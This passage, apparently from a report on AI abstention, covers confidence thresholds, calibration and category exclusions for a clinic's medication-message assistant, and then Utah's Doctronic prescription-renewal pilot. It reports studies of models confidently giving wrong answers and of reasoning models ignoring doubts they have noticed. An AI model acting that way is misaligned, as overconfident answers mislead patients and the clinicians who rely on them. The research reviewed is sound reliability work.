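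*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) presents a method whose guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows towards infinity. Lin and Dong tested it on two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and aimed for no more than 15 per cent of the released answers to be wrong. On medical exam questions, 13.8 per cent of the released answers were wrong, and the method released 58.7 per cent of all answers, 7.4 percentage points more than a method based on a confidence bound. On questions about a conversation, it released 46.2 per cent. Even this target, which would be far too loose for dose changes, required withholding around half of the answers.

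An operator must also decide whether to control average risk per request received or per answer given, a distinction Bai and Jin (2026) draw in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*. Controlling risk per request suits an operator with a fixed limit on total harm, but the few answers the system gives may be quite risky. If the operator wants to release only safe answers, risk per answer is the better fit. Bai and Jin's method covers both and accepts graded losses, so the clinic could calibrate on severity-weighted harm instead of a count of errors.

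### Where the confidence score comes from

All these guarantees hold for any score, even a useless one, but a poor score makes the system decline far more cases. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collects 27 methods of estimating a language model's confidence during medical consultations. It groups them by whether they use token probabilities, agreement between several answers or the model's own assessment.

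A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. Multiplying these probabilities gives a score for the whole answer with almost no extra computation. Long answers score lower because they contain more tokens, so many systems average over the length. A correct answer may also score badly because the model divides the probability among the many ways of phrasing it.

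Semantic entropy avoids the problem of phrasing by grouping several answers to the same question by meaning. Its value is −Σ q ln q, where q is the share of answers in each group. If nine of ten replies say to halve the dose and one says to stop the drug, the entropy is 0.33. If the replies split five, three and two, it is 1.03, and the system should be more likely to decline. The system has to write ten replies to send one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will still look confident. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) argues against relying on this signal by itself.

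The simplest approach is to ask the model how confident it is. This works even when the supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026) uses stated confidence partly for that reason, and partly because scores based on token probabilities vary with an answer's length and wording.

Self-verification is a version of this in which the model judges its own answer in a second step. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested it on five small open models with multiple-choice questions. Each model chose the answer with the highest average token probability. Phalod then asked the model whether that answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" as the score. The table shows error rates for one of the models, Qwen-7B, on hard science questions and on questions built around common misconceptions.

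| Signal | Science, 80% coverage | Science, 50% coverage | Misconceptions, 80% coverage | Misconceptions, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.369 | 0.362 | 0.444 | 0.392 |
| Self-verification | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| Total token probability | 0.235 | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.257 |

Self-verification cut the error rate at 80 per cent coverage by more than a quarter on the science questions, but by only about a ninth on the misconception questions. A model that has learned a common myth may well endorse it again when asked to check. The total token probability, without averaging, did better in three of the four columns and needed no second step. Part of its lead may come from better answers, though, because it was also used to select the answers it scored, whereas self-verification was applied to answers selected by the average. The smallest model, TinyLlama,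 tended to give its wrong answers on misconceptions higher self-verification scores than its right ones, so a threshold on that score would have raised the error rate among the answers it gave.

Another signal comes from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the final answer would be right. The system applies Chow's rule after every token, and stops writing once the predicted chance of success falls below the value of handing the case over. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the clinic's costs put the value of handing over at 0.9.

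Davidov and colleagues tested the probe with two small models on mathematics problems. On olympiad problems, the model Phi-3 got 16 per cent right when it answered everything. When it answered only the 10 per cent that the probe rated highest, it got 64 per cent of those right, against 34 per cent for the best alternative. A mathematics version of Qwen went from 43 to 91 per cent, against 75 for the best alternative. Those alternatives made their decision before the answer began or at a fixed early point, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probe beats signals that use the finished answer. Phi-3 was still wrong on more than a third of the few problems it answered, which is hardly better than excluding olympiad problems altogether.

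A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a clinic that rents a model usually lacks, but a second model can supply the score instead. In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) do this for systems that describe images, using a separate model to score how well the description matches the image. They reason that two different models are unlikely to make the same mistake. Raw matching scores proved unreliable, so their method also compares each case with similar images and captions from a reference collection.

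No signal is best everywhere. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated confidence, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement between answers. It also finds that the ranking can change with how researchers measure it, even when the answers are the same. So the clinic would have to compare the signals on its own graded messages.

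### Training the model to abstain

Developers can also train a model to abstain from questions it can't answer. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model on examples that label the questions the model can't answer. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error.

Such models are hard to compare with thresholds because each has a single coverage of its own, and a model that declines more questions will usually make fewer errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, therefore adjusted the threshold until both systems answered the same share of questions. They split the error rate at coverage c as follows:

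risk = r/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c

Here r is the original error rate, A is the net number of errors that training corrected as a share of the questions answered, and D is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. The clinic's threshold of 0.9 leaves the answers unchanged, so A is 0, and 30 of the 120 declined messages would have been errors, so D is 0.25. The formula gives 0.10/0.7 − 0.25 × 0.3/0.7, or 3.6 per cent, as in the first table.

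The researchers used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3 per cent of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 84.6 per cent for a threshold on semantic entropy, but only 59.5 per cent for a threshold on token probability. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall than the semantic entropy threshold, almost entirely because its training had also improved its answers.

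Zhang and colleagues then trained the same models for accuracy alone and added a threshold based on a probe. At matched coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than that of a third method, UCPO. The evidence for an advantage over TruthRL is weak, since the threshold did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. It was about 5 points ahead on the one reasoning model and slightly behind on the other two models. The evidence for an advantage over R-Tuning and UCPO is stronger, because a threshold on the original model, without the additional training, also had a lower average error rate than both.

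A threshold is also much easier to adjust than a model's trained tendency to abstain. The researchers trained versions of TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. By Chow's rule, these should make the model answer when its chance of being right is above 25, 50 and 75 per cent respectively. But in eight of nine settings, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three versions. An operator whose nurse is on leave can lower a threshold that afternoon, but retraining the model might not change how often it abstains.

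Training for accuracy often weakened the model's own confidence signals, but the probe kept working because the researchers refitted it to the new model. An operator should therefore expect to refit the probe and recalibrate whenever its supplier updates the model. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the ranking of methods may not hold for larger models.

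### Declining cases or excluding the category

When the operator knows only which subtask a request belongs to, Chow's rule implies excluding any subtask on which the system's accuracy falls below the threshold. The clinic assigns a penalty of 100 points to an error on a drug-interaction question, which sets the threshold at 0.95. The assistant gets only 75 per cent of these questions right, so without a score to pick out the safer ones, the clinic should exclude them all. For test results and routine renewals, the penalty is 10 points and the threshold is 0.5, which the assistant easily exceeds. The assistant gets 90 per cent of dose changes right, exactly matching their threshold of 0.9. Whether to exclude them depends on how well the score separates good replies from bad.

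If the score is as good as in the first table, abstention would send the nurse far fewer dose-change messages than exclusion, 120 a month instead of 400. Patients would get 270 correct replies and 10 wrong ones that the system would not have sent under exclusion. This comparison leaves out any mistakes by the nurse, which would count more heavily against exclusion because it gives the nurse more work.

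Exclusion costs less to run than declining individual cases, because a system can often recognise an excluded request before writing anything, whereas most confidence signals need a finished answer and semantic entropy needs several. Declining individual cases also requires calibration against graded answers, which exclusion does not, and this is hardest for rare subtasks. Suppose the assistant answered half of the 100 monthly drug-interaction questions. To show that its error rate on them was below 0.2 per cent, the standard from the previous section, the clinic would need about 2,300 graded answers without an error, using the same 1 per cent allowance for each threshold. Collecting them would take almost four years.

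An exclusion is also easier to audit than a threshold. If the clinic bans dose changes, an inspector can search the logs for a reply that changes a dose, and a single one proves a breach. A threshold's guarantee allows some wrong replies, so one wrong reply doesn't prove a breach. To check the error rate, the inspector would need hundreds of freshly graded replies and would have to confirm that nobody had changed the score or the model since calibration. The clinic can also tell patients in advance that the assistant doesn't handle dose changes, but it can't tell them which of their questions will score below 0.9.

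Where errors are severe, the strongest argument for excluding a subtask is that exclusion doesn't depend on the model's confidence in its answer. If the assistant is confidently wrong about a drug interaction, a confidence threshold lets the reply through, while a ban stops it as long as the system recognises the kind of request. Regulators therefore have good reason to prefer a rule like the case-law ban on Garfield to a promise that the software will abstain when unsure.

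Abstention is most useful when nobody can specify the dangerous cases. Kelly and colleagues found that strong models often failed only one of four close variants of a question, and no sensible category would isolate that one. The clinic has the same difficulty with renewals for patients whose kidney function has worsened, if nothing in the record identifies them. A threshold could catch those 18 errors while still letting the assistant handle the other 2,940 renewals, but only if the assistant's score is lower for these patients. The clinic can check this by comparing the scores of the wrong replies with those of the rest.

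## When the system's confidence is a poor guide to its errors

A confidence threshold works only if the system's wrong answers tend to score lower than its right ones and new requests resemble the graded ones the operator used for calibration. Either condition can fail without any visible sign, because the system keeps answering some requests and declining others.

### A change in the mix of requests

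Suppose 100 of the clinic's 400 monthly dose-change messages concern children, whose doses depend on body weight, and the assistant handles these much worse than messages about adults. The table splits the previous section's figures between the two groups.

| Lowest score answered | Answers about adults | Errors | Answers about children | Errors | Error rate, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
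| No threshold | 300 | 15 (5%) | 100 | 25 (25%) | 10% |
| 0.90 | 248 | 2 (0.8%) | 32 | 8 (25%) | 3.6% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 1 (0.5%) | 10 | 3 (30%) | 2.0% |

After three months of grading, the clinic set the threshold at 0.95, confident that fewer than 5 per cent of answers would be wrong. The clinic then took over a children's practice, and 250 of the 400 messages now concern children. If the assistant performs as before within each group, it answers 95 messages about adults and 25 about children, and gets 8 of those 120 answers wrong, or 6.7 per cent. This breaks the clinic's limit even though the assistant hasn't changed, because the guarantee covered only the old mix of messages.

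Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured this effect in a small language model trained to find answers in Wikipedia passages. When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80 per cent of the time on familiar material but only 45 per cent on questions from other collections, such as news and trivia. A single threshold therefore let through too many answers to unfamiliar questions. Declining every unfamiliar question would have thrown away many correct answers, though, because the model got 40 to 50 per cent of them right in most collections.

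To fix this, the researchers trained a second, much simpler program to predict whether the model was right, using the model's top five probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Half of the program's training examples came from one unfamiliar collection, and the researchers tested it on another. With accuracy held at 80 per cent, coverage rose from 48 to 56 per cent, while a perfect ranking of the answers would have allowed 75 per cent. A clinic could do the same by including messages from other practices when it builds its score, even if it can't predict what kind of message will arrive next.

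Newer models have the same weakness. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. They calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to keep wrong answers within 10 per cent, allowing a 5 per cent chance of exceeding that limit. When hard questions rose from a third to half of the mix, Qwen3-4B exceeded the limit in 47 per cent of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32 per cent. The researchers had defined "hard" by each model's own confidence, which could have biased the result. But when they used a different model's confidence, the three models still exceeded the limit in 31 to 39 per cent of trials.

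The change of mix doesn't account for all of this, because 9 to 11 per cent of trials broke the limit even without it. The method picks from 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of tries, and each trial measured the error rate on only about 590 questions, both of which probably contributed.

Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions removed the violations for Qwen and Llama. If the error rate within every group is below the limit, the overall rate is below it too, whatever the mix of easy, medium and hard questions. For the third model, Gemma-3-4B, 11 per cent of trials still exceeded the limit, because its confidence scores ranked its answers poorly.

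Group thresholds protect against changes in the size of the groups but not against changes within them, which an operator can cause by rewriting a prompt. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old threshold, the error rate among its answers rose from 7 to 20 per cent. Recalibrating brought it back to 7 per cent, but the model then answered only 36 per cent of the questions instead of 67 per cent. The researchers say recalibration takes little work because it needs a few hundred graded examples. For the clinic's dose changes, it could require another three months of grading after every change of prompt.

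### Groups that the average hides

Even before the clinic took over the children's practice, raising the threshold to 0.95 cut the error rate for adults from 5 to 0.5 per cent but increased the rate for children from 25 to 30 per cent. The assistant sent 3 wrong replies about children instead of 25, but each reply it sent about them was more likely to be wrong.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found similar patterns in five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose in all five as the systems declined more cases. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent in the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task about hair colour in photographs,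 the worst group's accuracy fell as the system declined more cases.

The cause is usually a learned shortcut, such as treating a chest drain as a sign of disease, which makes the model confidently wrong where the shortcut fails. Jones and colleagues describe each answer by its margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes the answers with margins closest to zero. If most of a group's margins lie well below zero, the answers that remain are mostly confident errors. They proved that when a group's margins follow a symmetric curve, such as a bell curve, a stricter threshold raises the group's accuracy if it started at 50 per cent or higher and lowers it otherwise. Real margins are often lopsided, so a group that starts above 50 per cent can also lose accuracy, as the children do here.

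One fix is to train the model to minimise its loss on the worst-performing group instead of its average loss. In Jones and colleagues' tests, this made accuracy similar across groups, and abstention then helped all of them. But the method requires a group label for every training example, and a clinic that rents its model can't retrain it.

The clinic can set a separate threshold for each group, because its records show each patient's age. For adults, a threshold of 0.9 easily meets the 5 per cent limit. Three months of messages would give 6 errors in 744 answers, and the upper bound on the error rate would be about 2 per cent, even after correcting for trying five thresholds in each of two groups. For children, no threshold in the table comes close to 5 per cent, so the clinic should exclude their dose changes. The assistant would then answer 248 messages a month with 2 errors, compared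 with 200 answers and 4 errors under the single threshold of 0.95. Adults get more answers because only the children's messages required the higher threshold.

Adding more groups reduces coverage further. Salem and colleagues also developed a method that guarantees a limit on the error rate in every group at once, by dividing the permitted chance of failure among the groups. Qwen and Llama never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but Qwen's coverage fell from 85 to 48 per cent and Llama's from 70 to 48 per cent. On a harder set, the models answered almost none of the questions.

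### Questions that lack a good answer

A confidence threshold doesn't help if wrong answers score as high as right ones. This can happen when a question leaves out something essential. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a dog owner with a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A parent could easily send the clinic the same question about a child.

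The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright, for reasons such as missing context, a false premise or the lack of an agreed answer. An AI judge counted how often 20 models declined, expressed doubt or pointed out the problem, and it was 88 per cent accurate on a sample labelled by people. The models did almost perfectly on one set of questions whose answers nobody knows, but almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

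Training models to reason before they answer made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. When one of them was allowed to reason at greater length, it became more accurate on answerable problems but no better at abstaining. It often mentioned the uncertainty in its reasoning but ignored it in its final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper on reasoning models, similarly concludes that they can recognise internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

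Kirichenko and colleagues found that searching a model's reasoning for signs of doubt led to more flags on questions that the model could have answered. A system prompt that described when to abstain worked better, increasing abstention without many more needless refusals, though the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. A confidence threshold is also a poor way to decide when to abstain. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, the best threshold handled 54 per cent of a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions correctly, against 49 per cent for a system that always gave the most common response.

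The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but at least one later model still tended to answer when it didn't know. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 57 per cent of the questions right on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, which was a record at the time. According to Live in the Future, when it didn't know the answer it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten, or roughly 38 wrong answers and 5 refusals per 100 questions on the test. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and they may behave differently.

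Training can improve a model's judgement of what it can do. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Without special training, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B chose to attempt all 722 problems in a programming test, although their average success rates were only 56 and 68 per cent, respectively. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward decisions that matched each model's record over five earlier attempts.

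After such training on mathematics alone, the smaller model made better choices about which programming problems to attempt, but it was still overconfident. It chose to attempt 83 per cent of them, while its success rate was only 58 per cent. The training also preserved the models' ability to solve problems, whereas fine-tuning them on the correct decisions alone cut their average performance to a third of its original level in mathematics and a fifth in science. All of these models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

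### Swapped evidence

The assistant may also receive a good question with the wrong evidence, such as another patient's record. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) simulated this in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* by replacing the passage or fact that a question relied on. They measured how well a model's confidence separated altered questions from intact ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Gemma-2-9B, a standard confidence score reached 0.74 on conversational questions about a passage, but only 0.57 on trivia questions with a passage and 0.54 on multiple-choice questions with a supporting fact. A swapped record could therefore leave the assistant almost as confident as before.

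The researchers' fix uses five versions of the model, each fine-tuned slightly differently. The system answers only if the lowest probability any version gives to one answer is higher than the highest probability any version gives to any other answer. Suppose the five versions give "halve the dose" probabilities between 0.55 and 0.8, and the highest probability any of them gives another answer is 0.4. The system sends "halve the dose". If one version's probability for that answer dropped to 0.35, the system would withhold it, because 0.35 is below 0.4.

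Under this rule, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 31 to 48 per cent of the conversational questions when the passage was right, but only 4 to 8 per cent when it was wrong. Most of the benefit seems to come from having five versions rather than from the rule. An ordinary threshold on the average of the same five versions, set to answer the same share of questions with the right passage, let through at most 8 per cent of those with the wrong one, compared with up to 16 per cent for a single model. With either method, the system declined more than half of the questions that had the right passage.

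### Rewards for guessing

Some of this overconfidence may come from how developers score their models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even a 1 in 365 guess at somebody's birthday, therefore scores better on average than abstaining. A model that admits ignorance will rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses, and developers who want high scores will favour the guesser. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit but could still mark "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

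They propose that each question should state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns more than abstaining on average when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which gives p > t

This is Chow's rule applied to an exam. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 0.9. Because the target is in the question, a single model can adjust its behaviour to do best at every level of caution. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring because they think a few separate hallucination tests would have too little influence.

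There is some direct evidence that rewards matter. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that it abstained less after the training stage that rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that rewards for long, confident answers push models towards detailed fabrication. Reinforcement learning can also distort the confidence score. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning but less well afterwards.

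However, better scoring may not be enough. In the previous section's experiments with TruthRL, changing the reward for abstaining made little difference. A model that fails to detect a missing body weight will give a dose under any scoring system, because it doesn't treat its answer as a guess. OpenAI's summary of the argument for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. That holds only if models can tell when they should be uncertain. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious, which would not suit a clinic.

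*Nature* published a later version of the argument in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. AA-Omniscience has already moved in this direction by reporting a hallucination rate as well as accuracy. Penalizing wrong answers can change a score greatly. The clinic's costs for dose changes imply a target of 0.9 and a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer. With that penalty, GPT-5.5's record result would score about 57 − 9 × 38, or −285, while a system that declined every question would score 0. The clinic's own questions may be much easier, but it should still ask suppliers how often a model is wrong as well as how often it is right.

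An operator can also test whether a model responds to a stated penalty. *Reproducing the experiments*, the code that accompanies the *Nature* paper, tests four leading models on 4,326 factual questions under different instructions about abstaining. The clinic could do the same with its graded messages. If the model declines no more often when the prompt raises the penalty from 1 point to 9, the clinic shouldn't rely on it to decide when to abstain.

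### Where a fixed exclusion does better

A fixed exclusion is the safer choice when the errors fall in a category that the operator can recognise from the request or the record. A ban on dose changes for children works however many such messages arrive. It also works on a model whose training rewarded guessing, as long as the clinic doesn't use the model's confidence to decide which messages the ban covers. Manchingal and colleagues' tests with harmful prompts show why using confidence that way would fail. Their Gemma-based system settled on an answer to 97 per cent of the harmful prompts, against 38 per cent of harmless ones. Those answers were refusals, so no harm followed, but the high confidence reflected agreement among the system's five versions, not whether the request was acceptable.

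Exclusion offers less protection against changes within a category that the clinic still allows. If doctors start prescribing a new drug to adults, questions about its dose stay within scope, but the error rate that justified allowing dose questions no longer applies. A confidence threshold might catch some of the errors if the assistant is less confident about unfamiliar drugs. A list of permitted drugs would be more reliable, because the assistant couldn't advise on the new drug until the clinic had tested the assistant on it and added it to the list. Neither an exclusion nor a group threshold can single out the unlabelled groups described earlier.

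Missing facts and swapped records can affect any subtask, so the clinic would have to exclude every topic to avoid them. It can instead use ordinary code to check the input. The code can block any reply about a weight-based dose if the record contains no recent weight, and can compare the patient's name and date of birth in the message with those in the record. These checks are exclusions too, but they depend on the record instead of the subject of the request. They catch only the problems that somebody foresaw. If a patient writes that the doctor has already agreed to double the dose, and the doctor hasn't, the message may pass every check and the assistant may confidently confirm the new dose. To catch that, the clinic would need a person to check the claim or a rule that excludes all dose changes.

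## Writing the limits into a permission, a label or a contract

A rule such as "no dose changes" protects patients only if its wording makes clear which requests it covers and someone can enforce it. A regulator can write such a rule into a permission, a manufacturer into a product's label, and a customer into a contract. Utah has published an unusually detailed permission for an AI system that renews prescriptions.

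### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic is a US company with a medical chatbot and a network of physicians who see patients by video. In January 2026, Utah announced that the chatbot could renew prescriptions for the state's residents. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed this agreement in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft".

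Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions. The office can agree with the agency that regulates a field to relax a rule for one company for a limited time. The Division of Professional Licensing promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, but only for renewals that follow the company's proposal attached to the agreement. A new prescription written by the chatbot would fall outside that scope, and the division could treat it like any other unlicensed prescribing. The office can also end the agreement at any time and for any reason.

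The chatbot may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the medicine. It may not start or change a treatment. The medicine must be on a list of 192 entries, which includes vitamin E, paracetamol and drugs for heart failure and Alzheimer's disease. The agreement also excludes controlled substances, which US law restricts because people may misuse them or become dependent on them.

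A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records. If the database shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests, and decides whether clinical guidelines support a renewal. Cases that fall outside the guidelines, look complex or raise a safety concern also go to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point.

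These limits differ in how much they leave to judgement. Two inspectors would agree on whether a drug was on the list, but they might disagree on whether a case was complex, because the agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without giving any. The agreement also limits how many times a patient can renew each drug before seeing a clinician, but it ties the number to the accepted standard of care instead of stating it.

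Physicians check the chatbot's work in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The signed text requires the company to report specific measurements, such as how often physicians agree with the chatbot, but sets no pass mark. A later Utah pilot with Legion Health, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions, did set one. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's system more than 98 per cent of the time over the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000.

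Some summaries of the Doctronic pilot give the first threshold as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which differs from the agreement the parties originally signed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office has amended the agreement so that each group of medicines moves to the second phase separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. Medical Economics (2026) was already reporting a threshold for each class on 8 January, so the company may have intended to work that way from the start.

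The amendment matters because, under a single total, rarely requested drugs could have passed with almost no review. Only five entries on the list are in the class for blood thinners, one of nine classes. If patients had requested every entry equally often, about six or seven of the first 250 renewals would have been for a blood thinner. If the groups match the nine classes, physicians must now review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance, including 250 for blood thinners. Even if they found no errors in 250 prescriptions, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent. A rarely requested drug could also still get little review within a large group. The cardiovascular class originally contained flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, alongside very common blood pressure pills, so 250 renewals in that class might have included hardly any flecainide.

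### Abuse potential and the severity of an error

In its proposal, the company says it excludes controlled substances to focus on medicines with "low abuse potential and established safety profiles". Abuse potential is the easier of the two tests to apply, because the law already lists the controlled drugs. But it measures how likely people are to misuse a drug, not how much harm a mistaken renewal would do.

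The signed list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. Hardly anyone takes the blood thinners recreationally, but a patient who keeps taking one after developing a stomach ulcer could bleed to death. Flecainide can itself cause a dangerous heart rhythm, especially in someone who has developed heart disease since the original prescription.

The list also included a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The remedy could count as uncontrolled because federal rules exempt some products that combine butalbital with other ingredients. The legal category therefore did not exclude every drug with a real potential for abuse.

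There is still a good case for excluding controlled substances. Someone who wants opioids to misuse or sell has a reason to lie to the chatbot, and if anyone can question it at any hour, that person has many chances to find a lie that works. Many controlled drugs are also dangerous in overdose, so abuse potential and severity partly overlap. But in the invented clinic, a rule against controlled substances would prevent only the dose-change and drug-interaction errors that involved a controlled drug.

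Severity alone doesn't justify excluding a drug either. Someone who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, so refusing a renewal can be as dangerous as granting one. The decision should depend on how often the chatbot would be wrong, how bad its errors would be and what would happen to the patient without it. On Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello judged most of the 190 medicines to be low risk. That is probably right, since the list has so many vitamins, antihistamines and eye drops, but it doesn't help much in assessing the few dangerous entries.

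The state revisited those entries after members of its medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, the office proposed removing flecainide and keeping other risky drugs under conditions:

- Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which also prevents clots, the chatbot would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and planned procedures. Any positive answer would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and a physician would see the patient at about day 90 and review the case twice a year after that.
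- The chatbot could not renew short courses of steroids. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.
- Patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can upset the body's salts, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal.

These conditions allow part of a subtask instead of excluding all of it, and they address the sources of harm more directly than a test of abuse potential does. They still have gaps. The signed list included ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug, but the proposed bleeding questions cover only the three drugs named. According to the memorandum, the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it calls for a blood test for chlorthalidone, which is on the list.

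The office relied on that description when deciding whether the chatbot should need access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has collected but not whether their kidneys have got worse. The office decided that Doctronic should recommend sharing the record, or offer a free video appointment, without making either compulsory. It reasoned that the list already left out the drugs for which a record would matter most, and that a strict requirement would shut out patients without a regular doctor, who make up 22 per cent of Utah adults by one estimate. The same memorandum weakens the first reason, because it names metformin and statins, both on the list, among the drugs for which recent test results are relevant.

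The office's Q&A page now notes that flecainide and butalbital are no longer on the list. It does not mention the bleeding questions or the limits on steroids among the changes to the contract. The page also gives a better principle than abuse potential for choosing exclusions. The office is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer would do and the harder that harm would be to undo.

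### The medical board's objections

The dispute over the pilot was partly about the list but mainly about whether renewing a prescription is routine work. Doctronic's proposal describes renewals as repetitive administrative tasks that clinicians often complete without speaking to the patient. In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) replied that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, because doses may need adjusting and new side effects or interactions may have appeared. It warned that patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The board also objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately.

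The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician was still approving every renewal. They listed the limits on the pilot's scope and noted that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

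The reply is a stronger argument against immediate suspension than against the underlying objection. The chatbot has a wide scope but little authority while physicians approve every renewal. The board's concern fully applies only when that review ends. Safety then depends on the list, the chatbot's questions and its ability to recognise cases it should hand over.

Both sides can find support in the office's May memorandum. The office accepts that changes in a patient's condition matter most in long-term illness, and that neither a database check nor one conversation with an AI reliably captures them. It also points out that covering doctors often renew prescriptions from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may supply an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. The chatbot is at a disadvantage compared with a careful doctor, but it may be better than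 a hurried one, or than letting a patient run out of medicine.

The early results were reassuring but limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and no disagreement between the chatbot and physicians had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, though the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the chatbot as often as with one another and that its mistakes tended towards caution, but the slides give no figures.

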